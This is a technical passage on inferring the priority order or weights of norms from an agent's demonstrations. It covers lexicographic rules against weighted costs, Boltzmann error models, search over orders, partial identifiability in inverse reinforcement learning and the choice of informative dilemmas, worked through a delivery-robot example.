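Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, also sort rules into levels, but they compare the largest violation score within a level instead of a weighted sum. In their example, collisions are at the top, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle level, and comfort is at the bottom. Of three trajectories, the one with a collision ranks last. The other two break rules in the middle level, with largest scores of 0.35 and 0.4, so the one with 0.35 ranks first.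 If the delivery robot's norms shared a level, the largest violation costs would be 2 for route A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so route C would be best. A demonstrator who prefers route C is not following a strict order of the two norms, but may be comparing largest violations instead of adding weighted costs.

### Imitating an order with weights

Weights can often reproduce a priority order if they are far enough apart. If each norm is either broken or not, weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, from the lowest-priority norm up, are enough. Breaking all three norms below the one with weight 8 has a total violation cost of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, which is still less than the cost of breaking that one.

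Chang and colleagues score driving software this way. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it, and a trip's "error value" is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In a small rulebook with weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, a car that has a collision and passes too close on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9.

Powers of two fail for violation costs that count time steps. With weights of (2, 1), routes B and C of the delivery robot both cost 3, although B should win if the grass ranks first. Counts need a larger base. If no norm's count can exceed $K$, weights of $1, b, b^2, \ldots$ with $b = K + 1$ always work, because the most that all the norms below weight $b^k$ can add up to is

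$$K(1 + b + \cdots + b^{k-1}) = b^k - 1$$

The largest count in the delivery example is 3, so the base is 4. With weights of (4, 1), routes B, C and A have violation costs of 3, 5 and 8, which puts them in the right order.

This base works for any set of trajectories, but a smaller one may be enough for a particular set. On the robot's map, any $w_1$ above $2w_2$ ranks the three routes as the grass-first order does. The weights fitted to the ten trips, 1.50 and 0.41, meet this condition. On a different map, the two models can rank the routes differently. If the paved path made the robot five steps late instead of three, the fitted weights would rank route C, at a cost of 1.91, above route B, at 2.03, but the grass-first order would still rank B first.

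No fixed base works for costs that vary continuously, such as distance or kinetic energy, because two trajectories can differ by an arbitrarily small amount on the top norm. Another formula wouldn't help either. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, cite the well-known result that no single score can represent the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. Each value of the top cost would need a separate interval of scores to rank all the values of the lower cost. Every interval contains a rational number, but there are more real numbers than rational ones, so there can't be a separate interval for every value of the top cost.

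Small probabilities have a similar effect. In any finite environment, large enough weights produce the same best behavior as the priority order, but how large they must be depends on the smallest difference in risk between two policies, so a designer who doesn't know the environment can't choose them in advance. Skalse and colleagues give Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a task for which there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward that never favors a less important goal over a more important one.

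Even where suitable weights exist, they fit badly into the Boltzmann model. On a trip of 30 steps, five norms, each with a violation count from 0 to 30, need weights of 1, 31, 961, 29,791 and 923,521. If $\beta$ is 1, so that the lowest norm has a moderate influence, one violation of the top norm multiplies a trajectory's probability by $e^{-923{,}521}$. Under this model, the demonstrator could be careless about minor norms but never about major ones. A single violation of the top norm in the data would push the estimate of $\beta$ almost to zero, and the lower norms would then seem not to matter.

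### Fitting an order to the ten deliveries

An observer who wants to infer an order therefore needs another model of mistakes. A simple one assumes that the robot takes the best route under its order with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. For the grass-first order, the likelihood of the ten trips is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^6 \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^4$$

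because six trips used the best route, B. This is largest at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The table compares the fits.

| Model | Route A | Route B | Route C | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass first, ε = 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −9.50 |
| Deadline first, ε = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −9.49 |
| Deadline first, ε = 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −10.99 |
| Fitted weights | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −8.98 |

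If $\varepsilon$ can take any value, the deadline-first order fits very slightly better than the grass-first order, although the robot was late on nine trips out of ten. It does so with $\varepsilon = 0.9$, which describes a robot that avoids its own best route. A robot choosing at random would miss the best of three routes two thirds of the time, so the observer should cap $\varepsilon$ at 2/3. The deadline-first order then fits no better than random choice, and the data are about 4.4 times as likely under the grass-first order.

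The weighted model fits better than either order, mainly because the order model makes routes A and C equally likely as errors, but the robot took C three times and A once. Suppose instead that each step down the grass-first ranking of B, C and A divides a route's probability by a constant factor. With a factor of 2.3, the log-likelihood is −9.01, almost as high as for the fitted weights. The apparent advantage of weights therefore depends heavily on the error model that the observer pairs with the order, and ten trips are too few to tell whether this robot uses an order or weights.

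### Searching among orders

With two orders, the observer can try both. With more norms, the search becomes combinatorial, because $n$ norms have $n!$ strict orders. Gradient ascent does not apply because the orders are discrete.

| Norms | Strict orders | Pairs of norms to swap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 45 |
| 19 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 171 |

Exhaustive search scores every order, so it is certain to find the best one. For each order, the observer must work out the best behavior and compare it with the demonstrations. If that took one second, ten norms would take 42 days. The observer can avoid some of this work by building orders from the top down. Once the top norms leave only one best trajectory, the ranking of the remaining norms doesn't affect the prediction, so the observer can score all the orders that begin the same way at once. For the delivery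 robot, any order with the grass norm at the top leads to route B, however many other norms there are.

Greedy swapping is much faster. The observer starts from some order, tries exchanging each pair of norms, keeps the exchange that improves the score most, and repeats until no exchange helps. The search must end because the score rises every time and the number of orders is finite. But the final order is only guaranteed to be at least as good as those one swap away.

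The search can get stuck even with only three norms. Suppose people choose 15 times which of two norms to keep, five times for each pair. They keep norm 1 over norm 2 in three of the five choices, norm 2 over norm 3 in four, and norm 3 over norm 1 in four.

| Order, highest first | Choices matched | Swaps from 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 1 |
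| 3, 1, 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10 | 2 |

A greedy search that starts at 1, 2, 3 stops there because any one swap makes the match worse. The best order is 2, 3, 1, which takes two swaps to reach. Starting from several orders makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Sampling methods can get out of such traps by sometimes accepting a worse order. In the standard version, the observer proposes a random swap and accepts it if the new order is more likely. Otherwise, the observer accepts it with a probability equal to the new order's likelihood divided by the current order's. In the long run, the time spent at each order is proportional to its likelihood, so the method also measures uncertainty. With the fitted values of $\varepsilon$ and the cap, a sampler for the delivery robot would spend about 82 percent of its time at the grass-first order. These proportions are guaranteed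 only in the limit, and it is hard to know when a sampler has run long enough.

### Tuning priorities to human driving judgments

Chang and colleagues used greedy swapping in ScenicRules, their driving benchmark with 19 rules. Those rules have more than 10³⁵ possible rankings if some pairs may stay unranked. To make the search manageable, they sorted the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and swapped whole groups, which have only 5,040 strict orders.

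Chang and colleagues scored the priority orders on the same human preferences from 92 scenarios that they used to compare violation measures. They could not test progress or comfort with these data, which left five groups of rules. They kept safety-critical rules at the top and searched for the best order of the other four groups separately in each scenario.

| Method | Agreement with human preferences |
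|---|---|
| One order for all scenarios | 80.97% |
| Order tuned for each scenario, swapping only neighboring groups | 85.08% |
| Order tuned for each scenario, swapping any two groups | 85.97% |
| Best of all orders for each scenario, by exhaustive search | 85.97% |

Greedy swapping converged within two rounds and did as well as the exhaustive search. But four groups have only 24 possible orders, so this is weak evidence that the method would work with 19 separate rules. Because the exhaustive search tried every order, a better search could not have matched the remaining 14 percent of pairs. Those mismatches must come from the rules themselves, the restriction to these group orders, or disagreement among people. Disagreement probably accounts for many of them, since the median annotator agreed with the consensus only about 84 percent of the time.

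The five-point gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Chang and colleagues appear to have scored each tuned order on the same preferences they used to tune it. Choosing the best of 24 orders in each of 92 scenarios could overfit those preferences.

Their method looks for the priority order that agrees with the most human preferences, rather than maximizing a Boltzmann likelihood. They first estimate which trajectory in each pair people prefer by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options, to the annotators' votes. They then count how many of these preferences an order reproduces, so the order itself assigns no probabilities. Maximizing agreement would be the same as maximizing likelihood if human judgments contradicted the true order with the same probability, below one half, on every pair. Under the Boltzmann model, however, contradictions occur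 mostly where two trajectories have nearly equal costs.

In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order favored changing lanes to give them more room, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. The tuning step therefore moved predictable driving above clearance. Chang and colleagues suggest that people instead chose this because they did not blame the car for a gap that the pedestrians had closed. If so, the swap fits the data for the wrong reason, and the tuned order could favor the wrong maneuver when the car itself causes the close pass.

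A better norm would deal with this more directly than a different order would. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car must either hit an obstacle in its lane or swerve into oncoming traffic. Their rulebook has separate rules against collisions that are the car's fault and collisions that others cause. It ranks the rule against at-fault collisions higher, so the car stays in its lane.

### Priorities with thresholds

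People may follow an order while ignoring small differences. Hüyük and colleagues built this into LORI, a method that infers ordered rewards from preferences between pairs of options. Let $d_i$ be the difference between options $x$ and $y$ in reward $i$. The probability that $x$ counts as clearly better at level $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_i (d_i - \delta_i))}$$

where $\alpha_i$ sets how consistent the judgment is and $\delta_i$ is the threshold below which a difference counts as small. A matching formula gives the probability that $x$ is clearly worse. With the remaining probability, $q_i$, the person is indifferent at that level and moves on to the next one. The overall probability of preferring $x$ is

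$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j < i} q_j$$

This function is smooth, so the researchers could fit it with gradients instead of searching over orders. The rewards can swap places in the order during fitting, so the method learns both the rewards and their order. Earlier methods took the attributes as given and learned only their order, which is closer to the task of an observer who already knows the norms. LORI requires the number of levels in advance, but Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few are usually enough, because a low level matters only when all the higher ones are nearly tied.

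Thresholds can make preferences circular, leaving no best route. In the delivery robot example, suppose keeping off the grass ranks first, but a difference of one step on the grass is too small to count. Route C then beats B, because they differ by one step and C is less late. Route A beats C for the same reason. But B beats A, because they differ by two steps, which is enough to count. Hüyük and colleagues point out that their model can produce such circles, while a single reward cannot.

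In a test on simulated cancer treatment, the first aim was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold and the second was to shrink the tumor. LORI learned from 1,000 preferences between treatment histories and predicted new preferences with 92.4 percent accuracy, compared with 89.1 percent for a method that infers a single reward. LORI had an advantage because its own preference model generated the data, and its accuracy varied by about 2.7 points between runs. The single reward got only about 3 more pairs wrong in every 100, even though the true preferences were lexicographic.

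The second application used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States, with 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs. Need depends on how long patients would survive without a transplant, and benefit on how much longer they would live with one. A single reward implied a constant exchange rate, with a one-day difference in need worth about a 1.6-day difference in benefit. LORI put need first and benefit second. Under its model, benefit could offset differences in need of up to about 60 days at an almost constant rate, but almost no amount of benefit could offset a difference of more than 65 days.

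This matches the actual procedure, in which the system offers each liver to patients according to how sick they are, and clinicians can decline it to wait for a better match. The result suggests another option besides weights and orders, in which a decision-maker trades norms off when the differences are small and refuses to when they are large.

### Testing norms one at a time

A similar combinatorial problem arises when the observer doesn't know which norms are in force. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) studied simulated agents that gather apples, keep a river clean and respect each other's territory. Their learner had 68 candidate norms, which can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. It watched three experienced agents and assumed they followed the per-action Boltzmann model.

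To avoid scoring every set of norms, the learner kept a separate probability for each norm and updated it as though that norm were the only one. This reduced the work to 68 small updates per observation. With five norms in force, the learner had found 83 percent of them after 300 steps, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real, down from 47 percent after 75 steps. Watching for longer helped it find more real norms but also made it accept many more false ones.

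Oldenburg and Tan found two main causes of false norms. Some false norms prohibited things that never happened anyway. For example, the learner inferred a rule against moving while the river was more than 55 percent dirty, a state that regular cleaning prevented. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. If one candidate applies when the river is over 30 percent dirty and another when it is over 40 percent dirty, the same cleaning supports both. Separate updates count that cleaning as full evidence for each norm, whereas a joint calculation would lower the probability of one once the other explained the behavior.

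The method infers which norms exist, not their weights or priorities. The agents carry out obligations in the order in which they arise, so they perform a minor duty before a serious one if the minor one comes up first. The shortcut would not work for learning a priority order either, because a norm has a rank only in relation to other norms.

Updating each norm separately can also lead an observer to reject a real norm. An observer who tested only the delivery robot's deadline norm would conclude that the robot ignores it, because the deadline gains weight only when the model also includes the grass norm.

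## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal

Even if the Boltzmann model is exactly right and the observer can watch as many trips as they like, the trips may not determine the weights. They reveal only the probability of each route, and different sets of weights can give the same probabilities.

### Scale and inverse temperature

Because β and the weights enter the model only as a product, the delivery robot's ten trips fit weights of (1.50, 0.41) at β = 1 and (15.0, 4.1) at β = 0.1 equally well. The second fit describes a robot that cares ten times as much about both norms and is ten times as careless. For the same reason, if another robot's fitted weights are twice as large, it may care twice as much or make fewer mistakes.

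There are several conventions for choosing one description:

- Set β to 1, so that the weights also absorb the demonstrator's consistency.
- Make the weights sum to one, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) puts the same constraint on rewards, so that a statement such as "within 0.1 of the best" has a fixed meaning.
- Set one norm's weight to 1 and read the others as exchange rates. For the delivery robot, one step on the grass is worth 3.7 steps of lateness. This fails if the reference norm has no weight.

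None of these adds information about the demonstrator. A task reward of known size can, but only if it varies independently of the norms. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each step of travel costs the robot 0.5 in battery charge and that routes A, B and C take 3, 7 and 5 steps. The ten trips then give two equations:

$$\beta(w_1 - w_2 - 1) = \ln 3, \qquad \beta(w_1 - 2w_2 - 1) = \ln 2$$

When β and both weights are unknown, β = 0.5 with weights of (4.01, 0.81) and β = 2 with weights of (1.75, 0.20) both fit the demonstrations perfectly. Even the ratio of the weights is uncertain, since it is 4.9 in the first case and 8.6 in the second. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) states that for linear rewards with $d$ parameters, the observer needs at least $d + 1$ options, because behavior depends only on the differences between options.

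A fourth route would solve the problem. Suppose route D is as late as route B and also avoids the grass, but uses one more unit of charge because it is hillier. The odds of B against D are then $e^\beta$. If the robot takes B twice as often as D, then β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the weights are 3.17 and 0.59 units of charge per step.

### A careful demonstrator reveals only a range

A robot that always minimizes its violation cost takes the same route for a whole range of weights.

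| Ratio $w_1/w_2$ | Route with the lowest cost |
|---|---|
| below 1 | A (across the lawn) |
| between 1 and 2 | C (clips a corner) |
| above 2 | B (paved path) |

If the robot takes route B every time, the observer learns only that the ratio is above 2, however many trips it observes. With more norms, the range of possible ratios becomes a region of possible weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* shows that the rewards under which a given behavior is optimal form a polytope, a region with flat sides, once the scale is fixed.

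Mistakes are what make the exact ratio recoverable. Let $L_1$ be the log of the odds of route C against A, and $L_2$ the log of the odds of B against C. Under the Boltzmann model, these equal $\beta(w_1 - w_2)$ and $\beta(w_1 - 2w_2)$, so

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{2L_1 - L_2}{L_1 - L_2} = \frac{2\ln 3 - \ln 2}{\ln 3 - \ln 2} \approx 3.71$$

The calculation requires the frequency of route A, the worst of the three for this robot. With weights of (3, 1) and β = 5, the robot would take route A about once in 3.3 million trips, so in practice the observer would never see it.

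The figure of 3.71 also depends on the exponential formula. If a route's probability instead falls as a power of its cost, the odds between two routes depend on the ratio of their costs rather than the difference. This model also reproduces the shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 exactly, but with a weight ratio of 2.84. Both models put the ratio above 2, and the difference between 2.84 and 3.71 comes entirely from the assumption about mistakes.

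An observer can assume less by requiring only that the expert be close to optimal. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares the rewards that remain possible if the expert is optimal, follows a maximum-entropy model, or comes within some distance $t$ of the best. If the weights must sum to one, none make the average of the ten deliveries optimal, but allowing the average cost to be up to 0.1 above the lowest possible cost restricts their ratio to between 1.67 and 2.5.

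The Boltzmann estimate, a ratio of 3.71, falls outside this range. An observer who accepts it must also accept that the robot is careless enough for its trips to cost 0.20 more on average than route B.

### Norms that mirror each other

Some norms are impossible to tell apart even from a demonstrator who makes plenty of mistakes. Take "always p" and "always not p", and a trip with steps 0 to $T$. The deletion cost of the first norm adds up $\gamma^t$ over the steps where p is false, and that of the second does so over the steps where p is true. Every step belongs to exactly one of these groups, so

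$$\text{Viol}_{\text{G}\,p}(\tau) + \text{Viol}_{\text{G}\,\neg p}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t = K$$

If the weights are $w_p$ and $w_n$, the two norms together contribute

$$w_p \text{Viol}_{\text{G}\,p}(\tau) + w_n \left(K - \text{Viol}_{\text{G}\,p}(\tau)\right) = (w_p - w_n)\,\text{Viol}_{\text{G}\,p}(\tau) + w_n K$$

The last term is the same for every trip of the same length, so it cancels when the observer divides by Z, and only the difference $w_p - w_n$ affects behavior. If trips can differ in length, $K$ differs too, and the shared part of the weights acts as a penalty on each step.

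The weights remain ambiguous even when they must sum to one. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's grid world, the two distractor norms were the exact opposites of the real ones. Listed in the order "in the good cell, out of the bad cell, out of the good cell, in the bad cell", weights of (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0) and (0.375, 0.375, 0.25, 0) lead to the same optimal behavior. Subtracting each distractor's weight from the weight of its opposite gives net weights of (0.25, 0.75) and (0.125, 0.375), which are both in the ratio 1:3. Someone who compared only the first two numbers would conclude that the bad cell mattered three times as much as the good cell in the first case and equally in the second.

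The published results are easier to interpret as net weights:

| Regime | True net weights (in good cell, out of bad cell) | Recovered net weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.668, 0.332) |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.322, 0.673) |
| 3 | (0.08, 0.92) | (0.082, 0.879) |
| 4 | (0.06, 0.94) | (−0.066, 0.934) |

In regime 4, the good cell's inferred weight was −0.066, while its true value was 0.06. The distractors made this wrong sign possible. With only the two real norms on the list, the weight could not have gone below zero, and even zero would have been closer to the true value.

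The near-zero weights on the distractors in the other regimes are also weaker evidence than they seem that the algorithm can recognize an irrelevant norm. The gradient pushes two opposite norms by equal amounts in opposite directions, so one of them tends to fall toward zero. The results do show that the algorithm found the right sign for seven of the eight net weights, but testing whether it can recognize an irrelevant norm would require a distractor that isn't the opposite of a real norm.

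Other overlaps depend on the map. On the three-route campus, the number of steps traveled always equals seven minus twice the number of steps on the grass, so trips there cannot separate the two concerns, but trips on another campus could. Each such overlap leaves a flat ridge in the log-likelihood. Cherukuri and Lala (2025) assume there are no such overlaps when they prove, in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, that an observer can recover weights from noisy comparisons.

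Demonstrations on a new map cannot separate the weights of two opposite norms, because the norms' costs add up to one at every step. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a matching result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If some combination of the features is constant, as it always is for opposite norms, experts in two suitably different environments reveal the reward only up to an added constant. Otherwise, they can reveal it exactly.

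### Norms that are never at stake

Suppose the delivery robot has a third norm, to keep out of the flower bed, and route E is the same as route A except for one step through the flowers. The robot gains nothing by taking E instead of A, so the flower norm never conflicts with anything. The robot did not take route E on any of its ten trips.

If we refit the other two weights, the likelihood of the ten trips is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{-w_3})$. A robot that gives the flowers no weight is half as likely to produce these trips as one that gives them infinite weight. At $w_3 = 2$, the likelihood is 88 percent of the maximum. A thousand trips in the same proportions would practically rule out weights below 3, but weights of 10 and 10,000 would fit almost equally well. The only evidence about $w_3$ is the absence of flower-trampling mistakes, and a perfect cost minimizer would avoid route E for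 any positive weight.

A choice between conflicting norms puts a bound on a norm's weight. When the vacuum robot waits for the puddle to dry, at a violation cost of 2.97, its weight on avoiding damage must be at least 2.97. Finding an upper bound requires a case in which the robot accepts the damage. Behavior therefore gives little more than lower bounds for norms that people almost never break, such as those against injuring others, yet these weights matter most in a serious dilemma.

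Demonstrations cannot reveal the weight of a norm if the agent cannot affect whether it is violated. For example, a norm that it must never rain has the same expected cost under every policy. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that if part of the environment changes regardless of what the agents do, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant.

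### Partial identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

These are cases of partial identifiability, which means that several rewards remain possible however much data there is. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the problem in economics and machine learning. In a Boltzmann-type model, the observed policy satisfies

$$\ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta \left[ Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') \right]$$

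where $Q$ is now an expected reward instead of a cost. Behavior reveals only differences between actions in the same state. In a grid with nine cells and four moves, that gives 27 numbers from which to infer 36 rewards. The missing nine correspond to a free choice of one number $h(s)$ for each state, because the reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \, h(s') - h(s)$$

leads to the same behavior as $r$ for any $h$. This is potential-based shaping. For example, a designer could pay the delivery robot 5 for stepping onto the lawn and charge it 5 for stepping off. Without discounting, the payments cancel on every trip that starts and ends off the lawn. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a single fixed environment, shaping and changes to the rewards of events that never happen are the only sources of ambiguity.

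In an extreme case, a reward can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still add nothing to a record of what the agent did. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of the observed policy is itself a reward that reproduces the behavior.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalizations that select a single reward, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Economists often assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model may still fit the data perfectly but mispredict behavior after the environment changes.

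Knowing the norms removes most of this freedom, because the observer has to infer only one weight per norm instead of a reward for each state and action. Some freedom can remain, though. Suppose one norm forbids stepping onto the lawn and another forbids stepping off it. Without discounting, the two norms have equal violation costs on every trip that starts and ends off the lawn, so such trips reveal only the sum of their weights.

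### Predictions in a new environment

Ambiguity about the weights does no harm while the demonstrator stays in the same environment, because all the candidate weights predict the same behavior there. It can matter a great deal in a new environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined rewards that reproduced the behavior of two experts in a toy domain under different assumed discount factors. About 40 percent of these rewards generalized poorly to new tasks.

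Whether a particular prediction is safe depends on the new environment. Suppose the delivery robot always takes route B without error, so its ratio is above 2. If construction shortens the paved path so the robot is two steps late instead of three, route B is best for any ratio above 1, and the observer can predict it with confidence. If the path gets longer and the robot is five steps late, route B is best only for ratios above 4, and route C is best for ratios between 2 and 4. Rawat and Rust note that some important predictions are robust even when the reward is not identified. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behavior in a third environment.

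When the prediction is not safe, the observer needs a rule for handling the remaining candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three approaches. With weights that sum to one, the candidates for the delivery robot have $w_1$ between 2/3 and 1, and on the longer path the approaches work as follows:

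- Picking any candidate and acting on it gives route B or C, depending on the pick.
- Minimizing the worst-case loss gives route B. It costs at most 0.67 more than the best route, while route C could cost 1 more.
- Minimizing the average loss, with all the candidates equally likely, also gives route B. Its average cost is 0.83, compared with 1 for route C.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer averages and show that planning with the average reward gives the right answer without a separate calculation for each candidate. In their work on robustness, they measure how uninformative the data are for a given purpose by the smallest achievable worst-case loss. If the robot must commit to one route, this loss is 0.67 for the longer path and zero for the shorter one, so the same demonstrations are fully adequate for one prediction and poor for another.

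A posterior, the probability distribution over weights after seeing the data, conveys this better than a single estimate. If all values of $w_1$ were equally likely beforehand, the observer would assign 60 percent probability to route B being best on the longer path and 40 percent to route C. But where the data carry no information about the weights, the posterior is the same as the prior.

Even a uniform prior favors some routes over others. Before any trips, a uniform prior on $w_1$ gives route A a 50 percent chance of being best on the original map, B 33 percent and C 17 percent. Lazzati and Metelli find the same kind of bias in the usual uniform prior over rewards, and construct priors that favor no policy. But such a prior depends on the map, so the observer would start with different beliefs about the delivery robot's weights on campuses with different paths.

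### Choosing informative dilemmas

The best remedy is to watch the demonstrator in different environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that behavior in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. In one test, the observer saw optimal policies for the same reward under discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, and the errors in the inferred reward were about a tenth as large as with one discount factor.

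An observer who can invent new dilemmas, as Kasenberg and Scheutz propose, can do better. If the robot is a perfect cost minimizer, each choice can narrow the range of possible weight ratios. For example, the observer can make the delivery robot choose between $m$ steps on the grass and $k$ steps of lateness. If it chooses lateness, its ratio $w_1/w_2$ is at least $k/m$, and otherwise it is at most $k/m$. Starting from a range of 1 to 1,024, ten well-chosen dilemmas determine the ratio to within 1 percent.

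In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove a similar result for general rewards. If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments recovers as much of the reward as is theoretically possible. If the observer must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

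When a demonstrator makes mistakes, the covariance of the violation costs, which also gives the curvature of the log-likelihood, measures how informative a map is. The table shows approximate standard errors for the delivery robot's weights after its first ten trips and after ten more of various kinds, assuming that the fitted values of 1.50 and 0.41 are correct. With so few trips, the figures are only a rough guide.

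| Further trips | Error in $w_1$ | Error in $w_2$ | Error in $w_1/w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.7 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| ten on the same map | 1.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| ten choices between one step on the grass and four steps late | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| ten choices between breaking both norms for one step and breaking neither | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The close dilemma is the most informative about the ratio, because its two options have nearly equal costs and the robot could easily choose either. The last row, which is not a dilemma, helps determine the overall size of the weights by showing how often the robot makes a plainly worse choice.

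*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to choose environments automatically. Its method first cycles through all the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase matched with 20 demonstrations what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it valued all the ordinary squares equally.

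They also tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. The figures are worst-case losses, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations.

| How the observer chose environments | Training environments all about equally different | Some training environments nearly redundant |
|---|---|---|
| one environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| cycling through all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| most informative each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |

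When the environments all differ from one another by about the same amount, using a variety of them is alone enough to get almost all the benefit. Careful selection matters when many environments repeat the same information. The experiments used small simulated worlds and experts whose β the observer knew. The best-performing version also skipped the first phase, which the method's theoretical guarantee requires.

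All of these methods assume that the demonstrator's weights stay the same from one environment to the next. They are also limited by the available environments. Villin and colleagues prove that more demonstrations reduce only part of the error in a new environment, and that the rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal. For example, if none of the available campuses gives the delivery robot a reason to cross the flower bed, no selection of them will show what it would do on a campus that does.

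## Testing the assumption of Boltzmann rationality

The limits in the previous section apply even if the demonstrator chooses exactly as the Boltzmann model describes, and real demonstrators may not. The model assumes that every trajectory is a separate option, that mistakes depend only on cost, that norms trade off at fixed rates, and that the demonstrator follows norms at all.

### Similar routes as separate options

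With the fitted weights of 1.50 and 0.41, the probability of clipping a corner rises from 0.30 to 0.81 if the lawn has ten equivalent corners, even though route B still has the lowest violation cost.

The same problem distorts the inferred weights. If the robot really treats the ten corners as one option, it will still clip a corner on three trips out of ten. An observer who counts the corners separately will expect more clipping than this and fit weights of (2.33, 0), as if the deadline didn't matter. If the paved path later gets longer and makes the robot five steps late, this observer will predict route B, while the original weights make clipping a corner more likely.

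Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the problem to the origins of the Boltzmann model, which comes from a theory of choice among a few distinct options. Trajectories are different because each one has many near-copies. In the simplest form of their alternative, LESS, a person first chooses a set of features and then picks at random among the trajectories that have them. If the features are the violation costs, the probability of a trajectory is

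$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-\beta \, w \cdot v(\tau))}{\sum_{\text{distinct } v} \exp(-\beta \, w \cdot v)} \cdot \frac{1}{n(\tau)}$$

where $n(\tau)$ is the number of trajectories with the same violation vector as $\tau$. The ten corners then share a probability of 0.30. The full version replaces the count with a density, so that near-copies also count in proportion to their similarity.

This correction does not depend on the weights, so the log-likelihood stays concave and the gradient is still the expected violation cost minus the observed cost. But the backward recursion for $Z$ no longer works as it stands, because $n(\tau)$ does not split into one factor per step.

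Bobu and colleagues tested the two models in a web experiment. Participants chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. A second group of 37 people saw two more good paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent of them would go left, LESS predicted 47.5 percent, and 41 percent did. The difference was statistically significant for the Boltzmann prediction but not for the LESS prediction.

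With 37 people, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the result is evidence against counting every path separately, but it can't show that people ignore duplicates completely. It also doesn't favor LESS over a per-action Boltzmann model in which people first choose a side, because that model would also predict 47.5 percent.

The evidence on inference is more mixed. In simulations, each model inferred preferences better when it had also generated the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. One task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. They estimated the normalizing sum from different random samples of trajectories and checked how much the inferred preferences varied. With one demonstration at a time and small samples, LESS was more consistent on the laptop task. With all 12 demonstrations together, the Boltzmann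 model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the test could not show which model was more accurate.

LESS also requires the observer to know which routes the demonstrator regards as similar. Violation vectors alone may not show this, because two corners at opposite ends of the campus could have the same vector and still feel like different choices.

### Mistakes that do not depend on cost

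In the Boltzmann model, mistakes with a higher cost are always less likely. But people also make mistakes out of habit or haste, and how often they do so may not depend on the cost. Someone who takes the paved path out of habit will seem to care a lot about the grass, and someone who crosses the lawn while distracted will seem to care little about it.

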